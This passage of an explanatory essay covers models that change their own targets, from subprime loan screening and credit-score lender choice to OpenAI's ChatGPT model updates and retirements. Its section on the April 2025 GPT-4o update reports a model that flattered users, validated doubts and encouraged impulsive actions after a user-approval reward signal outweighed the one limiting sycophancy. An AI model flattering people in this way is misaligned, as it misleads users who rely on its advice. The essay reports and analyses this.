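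Investors may work this out and pay only what an average unscreened loan is worth, which is $500 more than the amount lent. Turning away a riskier applicant then saves the lender $450 but costs it $425. The $25 gain doesn't cover the $400 cost of interviews, so the lender still has no reason to screen, even when investors aren't deceived.

Rajan and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, a lender collects soft information about borderline applicants if it sells a small enough share of its loans, and collects none if it sells a large enough share. Either way, applicants with good hard information get loans without extra checks. So default predictions should lose the most accuracy at low scores.

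### Subprime loans from 1997 to 2006

Rajan and colleagues tested these predictions on subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with recent credit problems. Their data cover most of the subprime loans that lenders sold to be packaged into securities. Lenders sold about 30 per cent of new subprime loans this way in 1997 and almost 85 per cent in 2006.

If loan officers use what they learn in interviews, two borrowers with the same score will often pay different interest rates. The FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the house's value) explained about 3 per cent of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 6.8 per cent a year for scores from 500 to 599 and about 2.5 per cent a year for higher scores.

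The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. The model included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. Of the loans from 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The errors were larger for later loans, even when they refitted the model each year on all earlier loans.

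| Year of loan | Error of the 1997–2000 model | Error when refitted each year | Error when refitted with house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

The last column accounts for the most obvious alternative explanation, falling house prices. The researchers gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time. This removed about half of the remaining error. The error left for 2006 is only about a quarter of the original 25.5 points, but that probably understates the effect of selling loans, because the data used to refit the model already included several years in which lenders sold most of their loans.

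Other tests fit the argument. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and small down payments. From 2003 on, they were also larger for loans with little documentation, where an interview would have added the most information. When the researchers predicted defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before loan sales had risen much, the average error was about zero.

They also considered whether cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. Lenders should then have charged those borrowers more, and interest rates at a given score would have spread out, but they converged. Borrowers might also have manipulated their scores. A manipulated score should fall soon after the loan, but such falls were more common among high scorers, for whom the model worked better.

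The main weakness is that the researchers knew the share of loans sold across the whole market but not the share each lender sold. The market-wide share rose steadily, so anything else that got steadily worse over those years could produce some of the same patterns.

The people relying on the models seem to have noticed the problem late. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 per cent. Rajan and colleagues also checked whether the safest securities had more protection against losses in the pools where the researchers' model failed most, which the agencies should have required if they had foreseen the extra defaults. The relationship was weak at best. Investors could typically return a loan only if it defaulted within three months, so the lender that had skipped the interview usually bore none of the losses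 from later defaults.

### The 620 cutoff

Comparing similar borrowers at the same time avoids the problem of trends. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) compared borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620, the point at which subprime loans became easier to sell. Someone with a score of 621 should be very slightly safer than someone with 619. But among securitised loans with little documentation, those just above the cutoff defaulted roughly 10 to 25 per cent more often than those just below it. The researchers concluded that lenders had less carefully screened the loans they expected to sell.

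Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, interpret the cutoff differently. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised lenders to check applicants with scores below 620 more carefully. A lender that keeps all its loans might sensibly do the same, because a thorough check costs about as much for any applicant but is more likely to prevent a loss on a risky one. Lenders would then screen less carefully just above 620 whether or not those loans were easier to sell.

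They tested this on loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at a credit score of 620, but the share that lenders sold did not. This seriously weakens the cutoff as evidence about the effects of selling loans. It matters less for the study by Rajan and colleagues, which did not depend on the cutoff.

On either reading, lenders' use of the score changed how it related to default risk. Lenders relaxed their checks at 620, and borrowers just above that score became riskier, as a group, than those just below. A model in which default risk falls smoothly as scores rise would not have captured this feedback effect.

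### Models that failed after the crisis

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) object that default models also failed in the absence of the supposed cause, private firms' sales of mortgage securities. Those sales collapsed around 2008 and had not recovered when the paper was written. Kiefer and Mayock used loans from 2004 to 2016, including ones that lenders kept. They found that both logistic regression, the traditional method, and machine learning could still be very inaccurate when predicting defaults on loans from years other than those used to build the model.

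Their explanation is that the model uses only information from when the borrower applied, while defaults often follow later events, such as a fall in house prices. The relationship between that information and default therefore changes over time. A loan that is large relative to the house's value may be fairly safe if prices are about to rise but dangerous if they are about to fall. This is closer to the drift that may have affected sepsis alerts during the pandemic, when the score's accuracy could change without anyone adapting to it.

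So a default model's failure is not by itself evidence that lenders stopped screening. But the objection doesn't answer much of the earlier argument. Changing economic conditions don't obviously explain why interest rates at the same score converged, or why the model's errors were larger for borrowers without documents even though they lived in largely the same areas as those with them. Lenders also kept selling mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after 2008, so the absence of private sales doesn't mean that they were keeping their loans. Both mechanisms were probably at work before the crisis, with house prices probably more important for the last loans.

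The two papers also differ on whether older data is a good remedy. Rajan and colleagues warn that adding it can make a model worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of economic conditions generally made logistic regression more stable, though it did little for the machine-learning method they tried. Older data may help if past conditions return, such as falling house prices, but it can't help much with a lending practice that has no precedent.

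### When a prediction changes its own target

Rajan and colleagues describe their result as a case of the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated from past data may not survive a change of policy, because people made their past choices under the old policy. In the invented example, let s be the share of loans at 620 that go to the safer applicants. Then

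default rate at 620 = s × 5% + (1 − s) × 15%.

A model fitted while lenders screen, when s = 1, predicts 5 per cent. The model does not include s, so it still predicts 5 per cent after lenders stop screening and s falls to one half.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) studies a narrower case, in which using the model changes the data. Subprime lending fits this case only in part, because loan sales also grew for other reasons, including investors' demand for securities. But buyers who priced loans by hard information gave lenders little reason to collect anything else.

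An obvious response is to keep retraining the model. Each new version is the one that best fits the data produced under the previous version. If the new version turns out to be the same as the previous one, the model is stable, meaning that it fits the data its own use produces. Suppose a lender predicts a default rate of p and charges higher interest when p is higher. Higher payments cause more defaults, and the actual rate is

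next p = a + b × p,

where a is the default rate that would occur anyway and b is how strongly borrowers are affected by the prediction. If a is 4 per cent and b is 0.5, an initial prediction of 5 per cent produces 6.5 per cent defaults. Retraining on these gives a prediction of 6.5, which produces 7.25, then about 7.6, and the sequence settles at 8. If b is 1.2 instead, the rates go 5, 10, 16, 23 and keep rising until the lender gives up. Retraining settles down when b is between −1 and 1.

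Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if ε < γ ÷ β. Here ε is how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β is how strongly changes in the data can change the direction in which the model should adjust. Roughly, people's reactions to the model must be mild compared with how clearly the data determine the best model.

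Rules with thresholds can break this condition, because a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose the lender at 620 interviews applicants only when the predicted default rate is above 7 per cent. A prediction of 10 per cent leads to interviews, and defaults fall to 5 per cent. The retrained model predicts 5 per cent, the interviews stop, and defaults return to 10 per cent. This cycle continues as long as the lender follows the rule, because any prediction above 7 per cent leads to a default rate of 5 per cent and any other prediction leads to a rate of 10 per cent.

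Even a stable model may not be the best one to use. In the first example, the predicted default rate of 8 per cent is accurate, but half of those defaults occur because of the interest the lender charges in response to the prediction.

### Why replacing Classic FICO takes years

The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, began working with them on new credit score requirements in 2014. A 2018 law required the agency to set up a process for approving new models. In 2022 it approved two, FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0. The three credit bureaus built VantageScore and sell it alongside the FICO scores it competes with. Both models use trends in a person's balances and payments, as well as rent payments where the records include them.

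Even after the models were approved, investors needed to know how the new scores related to defaults before the models could be used. An investor might know how often borrowers with a Classic FICO of 680 default, but not how often those with a VantageScore of 680 do. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac therefore had to obtain new scores for old loans, so that investors could compare the scores with how the loans had performed. They published ten years of VantageScore data in July 2024, but did not agree terms with FICO for the corresponding 10T data until December 2025. Nunes (2026), in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*, reports that the 10T data was released the following July.

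Lenders made the loans in these historical data using Classic FICO, when no one had a reason to adapt to the new scores. The data therefore can't show how borrowers and lenders will behave once a new score affects the price of a loan, a limitation that follows from the Lucas critique. The data also leave out people whom lenders turned down because of Classic FICO, and some of those who got loans despite a low score must have had other strengths. Both facts can make Classic FICO look less accurate than it would be among all applicants.

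Software and contracts also have to change. Loan files need a way to record which score the lender used, and Fannie Mae (2026) had to revise the data it gives investors, starting in October 2026. Even billing changes can be difficult. In November 2026, The Mortgage Collaborative (2026), a network of lenders, asked FICO to postpone new ways of charging for its scores because lenders' systems would not be ready by January.

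As with the heart formulas, adopting a new credit score means deciding where to set the thresholds, and mortgage agencies have done this in different ways. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans for many buyers with small down payments, will accept both new models from January 2027 without changing its minimum scores. According to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*, a borrower will need at least 500 to qualify and 580 to make the smallest down payment, whichever model the lender uses. Different people may meet these minimums under each model.

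### Choosing the more favourable score

In July 2025 the housing agency announced that lenders could use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0, without waiting for 10T. Lenders may choose a model separately for each loan, and may obtain both scores first and use the more favourable one. They must use the same model for everyone on the loan. If one partner has a Classic FICO of 700 and a VantageScore of 650, and the other has 640 and 690, the loan's score is 640 under Classic FICO or 650 under VantageScore, because the lender can't combine the 700 with the 690.

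Using the higher of two credit scores for each borrower can raise the default rate in every score band, even if no more borrowers default. Suppose 1,000 safer borrowers each have a 4 per cent chance of default and 1,000 riskier ones each have a 10 per cent chance. Two scores each put 80 per cent of borrowers in the correct band, upper for the safer and lower for the riskier, and the scores' mistakes are unrelated.

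| | One score | Higher of two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in upper band | 1,000 | 1,320 |
| Default rate in upper band | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Borrowers in lower band | 1,000 | 680 |
| Default rate in lower band | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| Total defaults | 140 | 140 |

The borrowers who move up are riskier than those already in the upper band but safer than those who stay in the lower one, so the default rate rises in both. If the fee is $1,000 in the upper band and $2,000 in the lower one, total fees fall from $3 million to $2.68 million, leaving 11 per cent less money to cover the same losses.

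The consulting firm Milliman used data on more than 45 million mortgages to estimate how letting lenders choose between credit scores affects default rates. *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting* (2025) estimates that if lenders always used the higher score, default rates among borrowers with similar scores would be about 30 per cent higher on average. That assumption makes the estimate closer to a worst case than a forecast. A later Milliman paper calculates how much fees would have to change for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to collect as much as before.

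The two score companies disagree about the policy, and both have a lot of money at stake. FICO's *Statement on FHFA's Interim Lender Choice Policy, announced Tuesday July 15th* warns of gaming and compares the policy to the lax standards before 2008. VantageScore's *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* replies that Congress and the regulator wanted competition, so the policy intends lenders to choose between approved models. That is a fair objection to the word "gaming", but it doesn't show that default rates within each score band will stay the same.

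The Business Wire press release *First of Its Kind Independent Study Finds VantageScore 4.0 Produces Superior Mortgage Risk Differentiation* reports that loans with a high Classic FICO and a low VantageScore were much riskier, while loans with the opposite combination "had the same risk on average". If this is right, letting lenders use VantageScore may add few bad loans to those they could already sell. But lenders could keep using Classic FICO for the borrowers whom VantageScore ranks as much riskier, so the buyers of these loans would lose much of the benefit of the better model.

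Under the FHA's stricter rule, the lowest score counts when a lender submits several for a borrower, according to Legal 500's *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0* (2026). This discourages lenders from submitting a second score, but they can still choose which model to use, since they may submit scores from just one.

### The position in late 2026

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore 4.0 from a limited group of lenders on 1 May 2026. The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender* says about 50 lenders took part and the score was used for more than 9 per cent of the mortgages the two companies securitised up to the end of August. In September, the companies began accepting the score from every approved lender. FICO 10T was still not eligible at the beginning of December, and Fannie Mae's *VantageScore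 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) requires Classic FICO for loans that a person underwrites without the automated system.

Use of the new score grew quickly. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of September's applications in Fannie Mae's system included a VantageScore. By late November, VantageScore's share of the mortgage securitisation market had passed 20 per cent, according to *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). The September figure is probably higher partly because an application can include a score that the lender doesn't use.

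In April the two scores had separate fees, which could in principle have reflected the different risks that the same number represents on each score. On 30 September Fannie Mae updated its policy to align the fees, according to its *Selling Policy Communications*. A 680 now carries the same fee on either score, so lenders can compare the two more easily and have more reason to pick the higher one.

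Lenders may therefore again know something that investors don't. A lender can look at both scores before choosing one, while the revised investor data will show Classic FICO or VantageScore for a loan. If investors see only the chosen score, they won't know how much lower the other one was. Measuring how much this matters will take time, because the first loans from May 2026 won't have a full two-year record until May 2028.

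## ChatGPT's model replacements, 2025 to 2026

Someone who asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether to refinance a house often can't tell which model wrote the answer, or whether the same model answered last week. A lender that switches from Classic FICO to VantageScore, by contrast, knows which score is in the loan file. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post from spring 2025, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. They use it for work and, increasingly, for personal decisions. ChatGPT gives its advice in prose, without a score or a threshold, so when the advice changes, a user can't compare two numbers the way a kidney patient can.

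### What can change behind the name

OpenAI can change several parts of ChatGPT separately. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which OpenAI sets by training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name. OpenAI also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Changing these instructions takes much less time than retraining, and OpenAI has done it overnight.

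A third part, the router, selects which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Later that month, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Finally, OpenAI can retire a model, which removes it from the menu.

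Suppose Leila, a shop owner, has ChatGPT edit her letters to suppliers, and one day they come back stiffer than usual. She couldn't tell whether the cause was new weights, a new system prompt or a router that sent her request to another model. The difference may also be chance, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and might answer the same request differently a second time.

### Early measurements of changing behaviour

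*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's improved considerably. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions in June, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

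The drop is probably too large to be due to chance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed only 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time.

Whether GPT-4 had got worse is more debatable. The 2023 study attributes many of the changes to a decline in its ability to follow instructions. But if about half of the numbers were prime, a model that always answered "composite" would score about 50 per cent, so a change in the model's usual answer could lower the score as much as losing the ability to test for primes. Similarly, a formatting mistake may stop code from running even if the program itself is sound. The distinction matters to anyone judging OpenAI's progress, but less to a developer whose software expected the old format, since the software broke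 either way.

The problem continued after those models were replaced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* also describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### How readily people follow a chatbot

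An unannounced change does more harm if users accept the answers without checking them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether people do this. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong.

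In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people wanted it. Some participants also earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The share of wrong answers below was calculated by subtraction.

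| | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| AI advice, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Putting money at stake doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the advice, but they still did about half as well as people who had never seen it. At those rates, they would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without the AI. When advice was optional, people asked for it less often if money was at stake. In the one experiment that measured confidence, with no money at stake, people who could consult the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those who couldn't.

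Marcoccia and colleagues argue that nobody can explain the result as sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too quick. The participants didn't know it was wrong, and they got no feedback. Stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered most of the same questions correctly, so a person used to such chatbots had some reason to expect a good answer. In this respect the participants resemble users whose adviser has got worse overnight. They bring expectations from a better system, and nothing on the screen tells them to drop those expectations. (The experiments don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree with an AI that was usually right.)

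*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gives a better idea of what an update could do, because its experiments varied the chatbot's accuracy. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles that tend to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the chatbot's answers with minimal scrutiny.

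In *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, Constantin (2026) reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. This can be consistent with a fall in accuracy of only 15 points, because some participants didn't ask the chatbot and others would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

If a chatbot is right on a share *a* of the questions, these results imply that it changes its users' accuracy by

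25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15 percentage points.

A chatbot that is right nine times in ten would raise users' accuracy by 21 percentage points. If an update made it right only eight times in ten, the gain would fall to 17 points. Users would get four more answers in 100 wrong than before but still do far better than alone, so their results would give them little reason to suspect a change. The formula assumes that people keep following the chatbot just as readily after the update, which is reasonable only while they haven't noticed the change.

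In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own business school, reports that people were far more likely to override wrong advice under these conditions. But wrong advice from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Outside the laboratory, users rarely get feedback this quickly, and someone who asks whether to leave a marriage may never learn whether the advice was good.

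### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it proactively. It later admitted that it had included too little information in its release notes.

The fault came from the last stage of training. The model writes responses, a program rates them, and training makes the high-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal, which had been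 limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher, as an invented example shows. A woman asks whether to quit her job and open a café. One answer points out that her savings would last two months, and another praises her courage. The main signal gives the frank answer 8 and the flattering one 6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the scores stay the same but that weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

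OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on user approval, much the same evidence that had helped cause the fault. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Managers gave more weight to the favourable test results than to that impression, which OpenAI has since called the wrong decision.

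OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded faster than Allegheny County, where the family screening tool kept receiving zeros in place of missing data for months. It probably helped that ChatGPT users could see the flattery, while hotline screeners couldn't see which inputs were missing.

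OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative
- add tests for sycophancy
- let some volunteers try certain updates early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

OpenAI also said it would give users more control over how the chatbot behaves. All of these changes apply to future versions. Neither of OpenAI's two posts mentions contacting people who had asked for advice during those days, some of whom may have acted on the advice they got.

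### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that within hours people were posting petitions and testimonials under the hashtag #Keep4o, and that within days OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the complaints and brought GPT-4o back as a "legacy" option.

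The problem came from removing the old model, so even thorough testing of GPT-5 could have missed it. OpenAI (2026) explained the problem in its January 2026 announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o. Some subscribers to its paid Plus and Pro plans had told the company that they needed more time to move certain work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI says this feedback shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and led it to add settings for warmth, enthusiasm and tone.

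The reversal was partial. GPT-5 remained the default, and one person in Lai's sample complained of having no access to GPT-4o on a team account. From September, the router could also switch sensitive conversations to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Those conversations were likely to matter most to people who valued GPT-4o for emotional support.

### The retirement of February 2026

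OpenAI handled the second removal differently, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said the improvements people had asked for were now in place and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged some users would find the loss frustrating, and promised to be clear in future about what was changing and when.

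Users had 15 days' notice, and subscribers had six months to compare the old model with its successors. OpenAI had no new fault to detect this time, because it had known since August that people would object. They did, and Wu found that posts under #keep4o peaked around the retirement, but OpenAI went ahead with it.

### Dependence for work and attachment

Lai studied the August protest using 1,482 English-language posts on the social network X. Two researchers coded every post. About 13 per cent mentioned depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27 per cent expressed attachment to it as a friend or companion. Ninety-three posts did both, which leaves 99 that mentioned only work dependence and 309 that expressed only attachment. Most of the remaining posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

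The two groups had lost different things. One creative professional had used GPT-4o as a "partner" in a business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. A user like this has learned which prompts work and which answers need checking, much as the doctor in the work on backward compatibility learned when her program was dependable. The user can relearn this with a new model, though that takes time. Others had given the model a name and thought of its replacement as a stranger or worse. Neither a better model nor good instructions for switching can make up for that kind of loss.

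Many posts also objected to having no choice. *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, The Decoder's account of Lai's study, reports that about half of the posts that used words such as "forced" also demanded rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups. Few posts used words like "forced", so the comparison is only suggestive.

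The sample has serious limits. The posts came from 381 accounts over nine days, and everyone sampled had chosen to use a protest hashtag. The percentages count posts rather than people, so someone who posted 20 times counts 20 times. People may also exaggerate grief or anger for an audience. The study is good evidence that both kinds of dependence exist, but it can't show how common either is among ChatGPT's users.

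Wu's later study is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, but it has the same selection problem. Its 6,270 accounts posted about ten times each on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini model sorted the posts into categories. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or the relationship, 31 per cent cited the model's style or the quality of its responses, and 11 per cent cited personalised support or a history of working together. Attachment again comes up more often than work, but people who lost a working routine may rebuild it instead of posting about it.

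Reactions also differed by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found a large contrast between Japanese and English responses to the August switch. Some groups of users expressed loss much more quickly, while others mixed in protest, irony and humour.

OpenAI's January figure of 0.1 per cent may understate how many people still cared about GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say how many users the percentage referred to, but 0.1 per cent of 500 million, the weekly number from spring 2025, would be 500,000 people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If so, and if one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. They also had to pick GPT-4o themselves, while those who did nothing got a newer model.

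Even so, the figure is better evidence of how many people still relied on the model because it measures what they did, while the posts are more useful for understanding what those people stood to lose. When a product has a very large number of users, a small share of them can be too few to justify keeping it running and still include a great many unhappy people.

### Whether the newer models had lost empathy

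Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this by putting GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, through 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems. Each model repeated each conversation five times, which produced 2,100 responses in total. Another language model scored the responses from 1 to 10. In the table, crisis detection means recognising that a user may be in danger, and advice safety means avoiding harmful advice or advice that a professional should give.

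| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in crisis detection and advice safety were statistically significant, but the differences in empathy were not. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting crises but more likely to give advice it should have left to a doctor. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

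Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misdiagnosed the change, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the shift in safety. The empathy scores are all close to 9 out of 10, so the judge's scoring may have been too lenient to separate a warm answer from a merely polite one. No human rated the responses, and the first author founded the company that makes the judge. The study also used GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, through the API with the researchers' own system prompt, so it didn't test what subscribers saw in ChatGPT in August 2025.

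OpenAI accepted that users had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and adjusted later models. Users may well have noticed a real difference in style and called it empathy.

Keeman and Keeman suggest another explanation, which is that GPT-4o's responses varied more and people remember the unusually moving ones. This is possible, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users didn't campaign to keep it. They reply that few ordinary users ever talked to o4-mini, which may be true but leaves the explanation untested.

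### Arguments over forced replacement

The crisis detection scores are a fair reason to replace GPT-4o. If a newer model is more likely to recognise that a teenager is in danger, keeping the older one available puts some users at risk, and they may be the ones most attached to it. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. But the advice safety scores favour GPT-4o, so the newer model isn't safer in every respect. In January 2026, OpenAI cited low use rather than safety as its reason for retiring GPT-4o, and said that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. That is a reasonable argument about cost, though OpenAI didn't say what keeping GPT-4o would have cost.

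Users who wanted to keep the model can answer that they know better than OpenAI whether the replacement does the job. In 28 per cent of the posts in Wu's sample that gave a reason, users said that no equivalent existed. A person who has spent a year adapting her work to one model loses the benefit of that effort on a date someone else picks. If she also relied on the model emotionally, a sudden removal could hurt her more than a gradual one, even if the dependence was unhealthy.

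The April update weakens the argument for letting users choose their model. People who tried that version liked it, and the rollback was also a forced replacement, yet few would say that OpenAI should have kept it available for those who enjoyed it. Users' preferences are good evidence about tone but much poorer evidence about whether advice is sound.

Most of the practical proposals accept that the company can replace models and deal with how it does so. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends gradual rollouts, clear schedules and a short period with both models available. Lai suggests optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. An overlap lets people like Leila compare the models on their own work, but its effect on attachment is less clear. Two more weeks with a companion might ease the parting or only prolong it, and the posts and model tests don't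 cover individual users for long enough to show which.

### Pinned versions for developers

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models use an API, which lets one program send requests to another. They can pin a model by requesting a dated snapshot, a version whose weights stay fixed, or they can use a general name that OpenAI may point at newer versions. Ordinary ChatGPT users cannot pin a version by date or number.

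| | Pinned snapshot | General name in the API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed until retirement | OpenAI can update them | OpenAI can update them |
| System prompt | Developer writes it | Developer writes it | OpenAI writes it, and users can add instructions |
| Which model answers | The one requested | Whichever version the name points to | The one the user picks, unless the router switches |

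Pinning a model version preserves its faults as well as its strengths. A developer who had pinned an older GPT-4o would have avoided the flattery of April 2025, but would also have missed any later improvement in recognizing when a user is in crisis. The main benefit of pinning is that the developer chooses when to switch, as long as it is before OpenAI retires the pinned version. Until then, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same cases and fix whatever breaks.

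Researchers need fixed versions for the same reason. In their first experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues let participants query a live model, which failed to answer about 10 per cent of requests. From the second experiment on, they showed saved answers, so everyone who asked for advice on a question saw one of the same three responses.

Developers could pin a dated version of GPT-4o, but not the later version that people had petitioned to keep. According to Wu, OpenAI said in March 2025 that developers could use ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o under the general name "chatgpt-4o-latest", and that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that nothing was changing in the API "at this time". Four days after the retirement, it removed "chatgpt-4o-latest". By August 2026 it had still not released a dated snapshot of the later version,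 and the newest snapshot available was from November 2024.

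## American and European rules for changing an approved system

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o at any time because no regulator had approved the model. Companies that sell diagnostic software to American hospitals often have less freedom, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of their products before sale. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards.

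That expectation fits a scalpel better than a trained model. A model's accuracy can drift as hospitals' patients and equipment change, but if the manufacturer retrains it, doctors begin using a version that nobody outside the company has examined. The FDA could review every new version, but doctors would have to use the old one until the review was finished. American and European lawmakers have settled on much the same compromise. The manufacturer describes its future changes when it first seeks approval and can then make them without seeking approval again.

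### The FDA's change control plans

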